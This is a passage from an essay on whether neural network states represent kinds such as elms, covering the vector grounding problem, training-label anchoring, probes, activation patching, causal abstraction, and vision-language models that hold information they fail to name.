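The two middle columns show most clearly why information alone does not fix content. In both, the label carries no information about the tree. But the network in the winter test has a state that training shaped to detect elms, though it now fails to do so, while the network that never improved has no such state. The label means elm in both networks, as does the word on the die.

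### Connecting vectors with the world

A language model trained only on text also has hidden states, which engineers call vectors because each is a list of numbers. How could these vectors be about things in the world, and not just about other vectors? Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. It updates a problem Stevan Harnad raised in 1990 about computer programs that manipulate symbols. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would only go from one unfamiliar symbol to another.

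Adding pictures is not enough to solve the problem. Inside a network a picture is another list of numbers, and something has to make that list about elms as well. Nor is it enough for the vectors to have the same structure as the things. Researchers have found that some models arrange their vectors for colour words much as the colours themselves are arranged, but it is easy to find some way of matching almost any two sets of things. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that two further conditions have to be met:

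- The vectors must stand in causal relations to things in the world that allow them to carry information about those things.
- The system must have a history, such as a history of learning, that gives the vectors the function of carrying that information.

The elm classifier easily meets the first condition, because light from actual elms reached the cameras. If Millikan or Shea is right about S, the classifier also meets the second. A language model is causally related to elms through people who have seen them and written about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not regard this as an obstacle, since most people know of enriched uranium only from others and can still think about it.

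The second condition is harder for a language model to meet, because how well it predicts text doesn't depend on what elms are like. But engineers often train the model further on people's rankings of its answers, which are based partly on truthfulness. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives the model the function of producing true statements about the world, so a false statement about elms is a failure to perform that function.

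There are two reasons for caution. First, people can reward only what they believe to be true, so if everyone who ranked the answers shared Ruth's belief about elms, training would favour the answer that elms are evergreen. The model's function might then be to produce answers that people approve of. Second, we cannot tell from the function of the whole model which of its vectors is about elms. Landau and Keren therefore ask researchers to identify the states that carry content and show how those states contribute to success and failure. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the problem concerns how representations connect with things in the world, but says it remains unsolved.

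### Whether the training labels anchor the output

Cappelen and Dever start from the output instead. In their main example, a bank's program, SmartCredit, rejects Lucie's mortgage application because it classifies her as high risk. They ask what makes the output mean "high risk", and argue that studying the network's numbers won't reveal the answer, just as studying a banknote's fibres won't reveal why it is valuable.

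Cappelen and Dever answer by adapting Kripke's account of naming. SmartCredit never pointed at anything and doesn't intend to use words as other people do, so they propose that its training anchors its output to the property of being high risk, much as a naming ceremony attaches a name to a baby. In that training, programmers gave SmartCredit old cases that people had labelled "high risk" or "low risk", and adjusted the network according to how well its output matched the labels.

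The disjunction problem returns if some of the labels are wrong. Suppose a programmer, Pat, mistakenly labels three reliable borrowers "high risk". If the output means whatever all the cases with that label have in common, it means something like "high risk, or one of those three people". If it means the property Pat intended to mark, it means "high risk". Similarly, if the botanists' intentions count, a few mislabelled beeches among the training photographs would not prevent the output "elm" from meaning elm.

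The scoring method may matter as well. Suppose a borrower really is high risk, and SmartCredit lowers its estimate of the probability from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The penalty rises by less than 2 per cent under one common method, the Brier score, but by half under another, the log-loss score. Programs trained with different scores will therefore make different mistakes, and might be anchored to different properties. Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing between such possibilities by adopting whichever theory of content gives the program's interpreters the most knowledge.

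This principle is awkward for a poor classifier. Nobody can know that a tree is an elm just from a label that is right 64 per cent of the time, so reading the label as "elm" provides little or no knowledge. Its proponents could answer that the principle selects a general theory for many programs, and that one bad program does not make the theory a bad choice. But they also let the choice depend on a program's surroundings and on how its users plan to use the output, which weakens that answer.

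Cappelen and Dever leave aside internal states that never appear as output, so their theory supports the claim that the label "elm" means elm, but not yet any claim about S. The label and S can differ in accuracy even in a good network. Suppose a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time until a programmer accidentally swaps the two labels in the final step. Its accuracy falls to 10 per cent. But S still occurs mostly when there is an elm in the photograph, as it did in training, so on Millikan's and Shea's theories S is still mostly right.

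## Do real networks hold information about kinds that they misclassify?

A classifier may label a beech "elm" because its earlier layers produce much the same numbers for both trees, so that nothing later in the network could tell them apart. It may also do so because the last layer mishandles numbers that do differ. Researchers can't tell which from the label alone, but if they have the network's files, they can find out by recording its hidden states and changing them while the network runs.

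### Reading a state from outside

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read some property from another network's hidden states. To probe the elm classifier, they would run it on photographs that botanists have labelled, record the list of numbers h₁ to hₙ that one layer produces for each photograph, and train the probe to predict the kind of tree from those numbers alone. The classifier itself does not change. A linear probe, the commonest sort, gives each number a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

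P(elm) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b))

Training sets the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b. If the classifier labels 65 per cent of new photographs correctly and the probe labels 95 per cent correctly, the layer carries information that the classifier's answers do not reflect.

However, a flexible probe might learn to compute the answer or memorise its training examples. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) guarded against this by training the same probes on randomly shuffled labels. A probe that does well with the real labels and badly with the shuffled ones is probably using information that was already in the network's states.

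Retraining a classifier's last layer is nearly the same procedure, since that layer also weights and adds the numbers it receives. In 2022 Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson tried this on networks trained to classify pictures of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Nearly all the waterbirds in the training set appeared against water and nearly all the landbirds against land, and the trained networks often mislabelled a waterbird on land. The researchers froze the earlier layers and retrained only the last one, on a small set in which the background did not predict the type of bird. The networks then made far fewer of these mistakes. The earlier layers had already carried information about the birds, but the original last layer had relied too heavily on the background.

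### From information to representation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed three criteria for when a network's state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. A successful probe shows only that the state meets the first criterion.

Suppose the elm classifier's last hidden layer produces two numbers. The first is high when a leaf has the lopsided base typical of elms, and the second is high when the photograph shows park railings. The last layer outputs "elm" whenever the second number is high and ignores the first. A probe could learn to identify elms from the first number, but researchers could change that number without changing any of the classifier's labels.

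Real models also carry information that has no bearing on their task. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models on questions accompanied by irrelevant images, and trained probes on the vectors that each model's language part received. With 20 categories to choose from, the probes identified the image's category 74 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for guessing.

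To test whether a network uses a state, researchers have to change the state and watch the output. In activation patching, they run the network on one input but replace some of its activations with those it produces for another. They could run the elm classifier on a photograph of a beech that it labels correctly and insert the pattern S from a photograph of an elm. If the label changes to "elm", the later layers use S. This result also bears on the third criterion, since a state that does not fit the photograph has made the network treat a beech as an elm.

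Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this idea exact. They ask when a complicated system L, such as a network, carries out a simpler procedure H. For the elm classifier, H might have two steps: settle on a kind of tree, then output its name. A translation τ turns states of the network into states of the procedure, and ω matches each change i to the network with a change to the procedure. L carries out H if, for every such change:

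τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

The equation holds when changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as making the matching change in the simple procedure. Inserting S should therefore have the same effect as setting the kind to "elm". The equation doesn't require the network to classify a given photograph correctly, so a network that misclassifies most beeches can satisfy it perfectly, as long as its label always follows from S in the way the procedure describes.

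The relevant state can consist of several numbers. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, two units of a small network receive the inputs x₁ and x₂. One unit's value is the larger of x₁ − x₂ and zero, and the other's is the larger of x₂ − x₁ and zero. The two values are equal exactly when the inputs are equal, so the units together record whether the inputs are equal, although neither does so alone. But if researchers may translate states however they like, they can find almost any procedure in almost any network. Geiger and colleagues warn that looser rules for matching would allow too many claims about representation.

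A language model that learned the board game Othello shows what it takes to meet all three criteria. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, reports that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the model only on lists of moves. Probes could then read from its states whether each square of the board was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When Li's team altered the states so that the probes read a different board, the model output moves that were legal on that board. The altered states misrepresented the actual game, and the model's moves depended on them.

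Even this test does not show whether S is about elms or only about a pattern of leaves, unless researchers use photographs that contain one without the other.

### Models that distinguish kinds they cannot name

Much of the recent evidence comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In most of them, an image encoder turns a picture into vectors, a projector converts these into input for the language model, and the language model produces the answer. Researchers can therefore compare what a probe reads from each part with the final answer.

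Zhang, Unell and colleagues did this with photographs of 102 kinds of flower in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024). They asked an open model, LLaVA-1.5, what was in each picture, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the right name. Chandhok and colleagues ran a similar comparison on dog breeds, bird species and everyday objects, and gave the models a list of names to choose from. The first row below comes from Zhang's team and the others from Chandhok's. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

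| Pictures and model | Probe on the image encoder | Probe on the language model's final states | Answers in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion) | 98.6% | 96.2% | 5.9% |
| Dog breeds, LLaVA-NeXT (7 billion) | 90.4% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Bird species, LLaVA-NeXT (7 billion) | 90.0% | 22.5% | 18.0% |
| Dog breeds, LLaVA-NeXT (34 billion) | 91.0% | 51.3% | 49.4% |
| Everyday objects, LLaVA-NeXT (7 billion) | 97.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

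The models named everyday objects nearly as well as the probes did. They failed on kinds that look alike and have less common names, as most people do with elms and beeches.

The models' training explains much of the failure. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the names of 1,000 kinds of object occurred in LLaVA-1.5's training data. The model correctly identified 82.7 per cent of the pictures when a name occurred more than 10,000 times, but only 3 per cent when it occurred fewer than ten times. The encoder's performance showed no such pattern. When the researchers trained only the projector on labelled flowers, the model named 97.6 per cent of them correctly. Chandhok's team found that only 0.17 per cent of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA's parts jointly concerned dog breeds.

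The untrained model resembles the French forester who can tell elms from beeches but does not know the English word "elm", except that the forester uses the distinction in his work. Zhang's team tested whether a model could use what it had not learned to name. They wrote multiple-choice questions that depended on recognising an object without naming it, such as which region a pictured animal came from. LLaVA-1.5 got about 38 per cent right from the picture, and 55.9 per cent when the researchers told it what the object was. Guessing would get 25 per cent. So the model made only limited use of the information, even when it did not have to produce the name.

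Zhang's team could still use probes to identify the kind of flower at the end of the language model, whereas Chandhok's team could recover little about dogs or birds there. This may be partly because Zhang's team averaged the final states for the whole input, including the picture, while Chandhok's averaged the language model's output states. But Zhang's team did almost as well, at 94.5 per cent, with only the state at the last position, so the models and the pictures probably matter too.

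A low score on answers in words may also reflect how a model has to answer rather than what it can distinguish. A model that correctly answers "a flower" gets no credit in Zhang's open-ended test. When the choice was between only two of the 1,000 kinds of object, LLaVA-1.5 was just 6 percentage points behind CLIP, the encoder it uses. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, found that the form of the answer can determine which of two models looks better. Two models tied when the answer choices were English names, but one led by 39 points when the choices used one coordinate system, and the other led by 54 points when they used another.

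All these comparisons need access to a model's internal states, so Chandhok's team could not include commercial systems such as GPT-4V and Gemini. The figures come from older and fairly small open models, and newer models may name dogs and flowers much better.

### Whether the rest of the model uses the information

A probe that needs thousands of labelled examples leaves some doubt about whether the information was there in a usable form. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, mostly avoided that doubt by comparing the encoder's vectors directly. In one task, a point is marked in one photograph and the model must pick the matching point from four in another photograph of the same scene. The researchers chose the point whose vector was most similar to the first point's. With the DINOv2 encoder, this method was right 82 per cent of the time. A vision-language model built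 on the same unchanged encoder was right 17 per cent of the time, and 25 per cent when the researchers replaced the pictures with blank ones.

The information seems to have survived through most of the model. In four of the six tasks, Fu and colleagues repeated their direct comparisons on the vectors inside the projector and the language model and found little loss, apart from some sharp drops at the last layer. They then trained each part of the model separately on 5,000 examples per task, with the same number of adjustable weights. Training the language model helped most in nearly every task, which is good evidence that it had made poor use of the information it received. None of the tasks required naming a kind, though, so the study supports a general claim about these models rather than a claim about how they classify flowers or dogs.

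*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on pictures altered so that the number of some familiar feature was wrong (a dog with five legs would be an example). Models often gave the usual number instead of the one shown. Among these errors, probes at some middle layer gave the true number a probability of more than half in 49.8 per cent of cases for a smaller Qwen model and 62.5 per cent for a larger one. In later layers the usual number replaced the true one. In these cases, an earlier state of the model matched the picture even though its output matched the stereotype. But the researchers could pick any suitable middle layer for each picture, which gave the probes several chances to find the true number.

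*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) looked at 83 cases in which altering a picture hardly changed a model's answers. Probes on the encoders of six models could tell the altered pictures from the originals 72 to 79 per cent of the time. The researchers subtracted from this the share of cases in which the answer changed, which left a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. The gap is inflated because a probe that guesses between two options is right half the time, while a model that ignores the change scores zero.

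Interventions on vision-language models are rarer than probes. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) masked parts of the input to highlight the regions of a picture that a model's deeper layers weighted most. This raised accuracy in four model families without further training. The deeper layers had apparently given most weight to the right part of the picture even when the model's answer was wrong. The result shows that the models could use the evidence when it was highlighted, but it does not identify a state that represents any particular kind.

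A probe on the encoder can also miss information that the network uses, so the full model may be able to do a task even when the probe does badly. Chandhok's team found that models answered questions about the relative positions of objects correctly more often than probes on their encoders did. The language model may have combined the encoder's vectors in a way that a linear probe could not. The probes also read an average over the whole picture, which may have removed information about position. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the visual vectors in three models and found that the language part could largely make up for the damage. *Sophon* (2026) reports the opposite of Chandhok's result for a task about direction, where probes on the middle and later layers of several encoders were right 83 to 85 per cent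 of the time and the full models only 35 to 55 per cent.

### Right answers among the wrong ones

Language models show a similar gap. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four models answer questions freely and checked the answers. They then trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether an answer was correct. The probes worked best on the states at the words of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one model on trivia questions, a probe scored a random right answer above a random wrong one about 85 per cent of the time (chance is 50 per cent).

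The researchers then had a model answer each question 30 times and let the probe choose among the answers. Suppose a model answers 25 times that elms are evergreen and five times that they shed their leaves. A majority vote would choose the wrong answer, but a probe might choose the right one. For trivia questions that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right, the probe improved accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points.

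These states carry information about whether an answer is correct, which is different from information about elms. That information may reflect, for example, how often similar sentences occurred in the training text. It is specific to the type of question. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on another that required different skills, it rarely did better than a method that used only the probabilities the model gave to its own words. They did not change the states to see whether the answers would change too, so their result meets Harding's first criterion but does not test the second.

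### High scores without the kind

Networks can also score well without representing the kind they appear to recognise. This problem is usually called shortcut learning, a name Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave it in 2020. A network learns a shortcut when it relies on a property that works in ordinary tests but fails when conditions change. The elm classifier that ignores leaves and detects railings labels every tree correctly as long as railings stand beside all the elms and none of the beeches. Patching would expose the shortcut, because inserting the state for railings would change the label, while inserting the state for a lopsided leaf would not.

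A network can use memory as a shortcut, just as it can use an image's background. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested vision-language models on classic visual illusions, such as those in which two equal lines look unequal. Models could do well on the familiar versions, but when the researchers altered a picture so that the correct answer changed, many gave the same answer as before. Their scores on the familiar versions had partly measured how well they reproduced what people have written about famous illusions.

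In 2025 Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley raised a different doubt about correct output. They compared pairs of small networks that each produce a single picture, such as a skull. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other in the ordinary way to reproduce the same picture. The two pictures were almost identical. But changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network might open the skull's mouth or close one eye, while similar changes in the other network warped the picture in ways that matched none of its features.

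The researchers describe the second network as having a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one feature in several unconnected places, and entangled because one part of the network affects several features that ought to be independent. If a classifier were like this, one set of numbers might respond to elms in leaf and an unrelated set to bare elms. The classifier could be right every time without any single state that stood for elms.

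This is a real possibility, but the experiment is limited evidence for it. The networks were tiny and did not classify anything, and the claim that large networks have the same defect is still a hypothesis. A disordered network may also still have representations. The two units in Geiger and colleagues' example record a match only together, and scattered states might represent elms in the same way. Researchers would have to find all of these states before they could test whether the network used them together.

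### What a score guarantees

There is a lower limit on how little information the states can carry. A classifier computes its label from the layer before, so the label cannot carry more information about the tree than that layer does:

I(kind, label) ≤ I(kind, hidden state)

The classifier that labelled 90 per cent of each kind of tree correctly produced labels carrying 0.53 bits of information about the kind, so its last hidden layer must carry at least that much. In the example with the railings, the layer carries this information only because railings and elms happen to appear together in the photographs. A high score therefore guarantees that the layer carries information about the kinds in the test, but not that it has a state that represents them.

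A classifier's labels set no matching upper limit on the information in its hidden layers. When the labels carry no information, a hidden layer may also carry none, or it may separate the kinds completely. LLaVA-1.5 came close to the second case, since it named 6 per cent of the flowers while a probe on its last layer identified 96 per cent. The 90-point difference measures information missing from the model's answers. It does not show that the model represented the flowers in Harding's sense, because nobody changed the states that the probe read to test whether the model's other behaviour depended on them.
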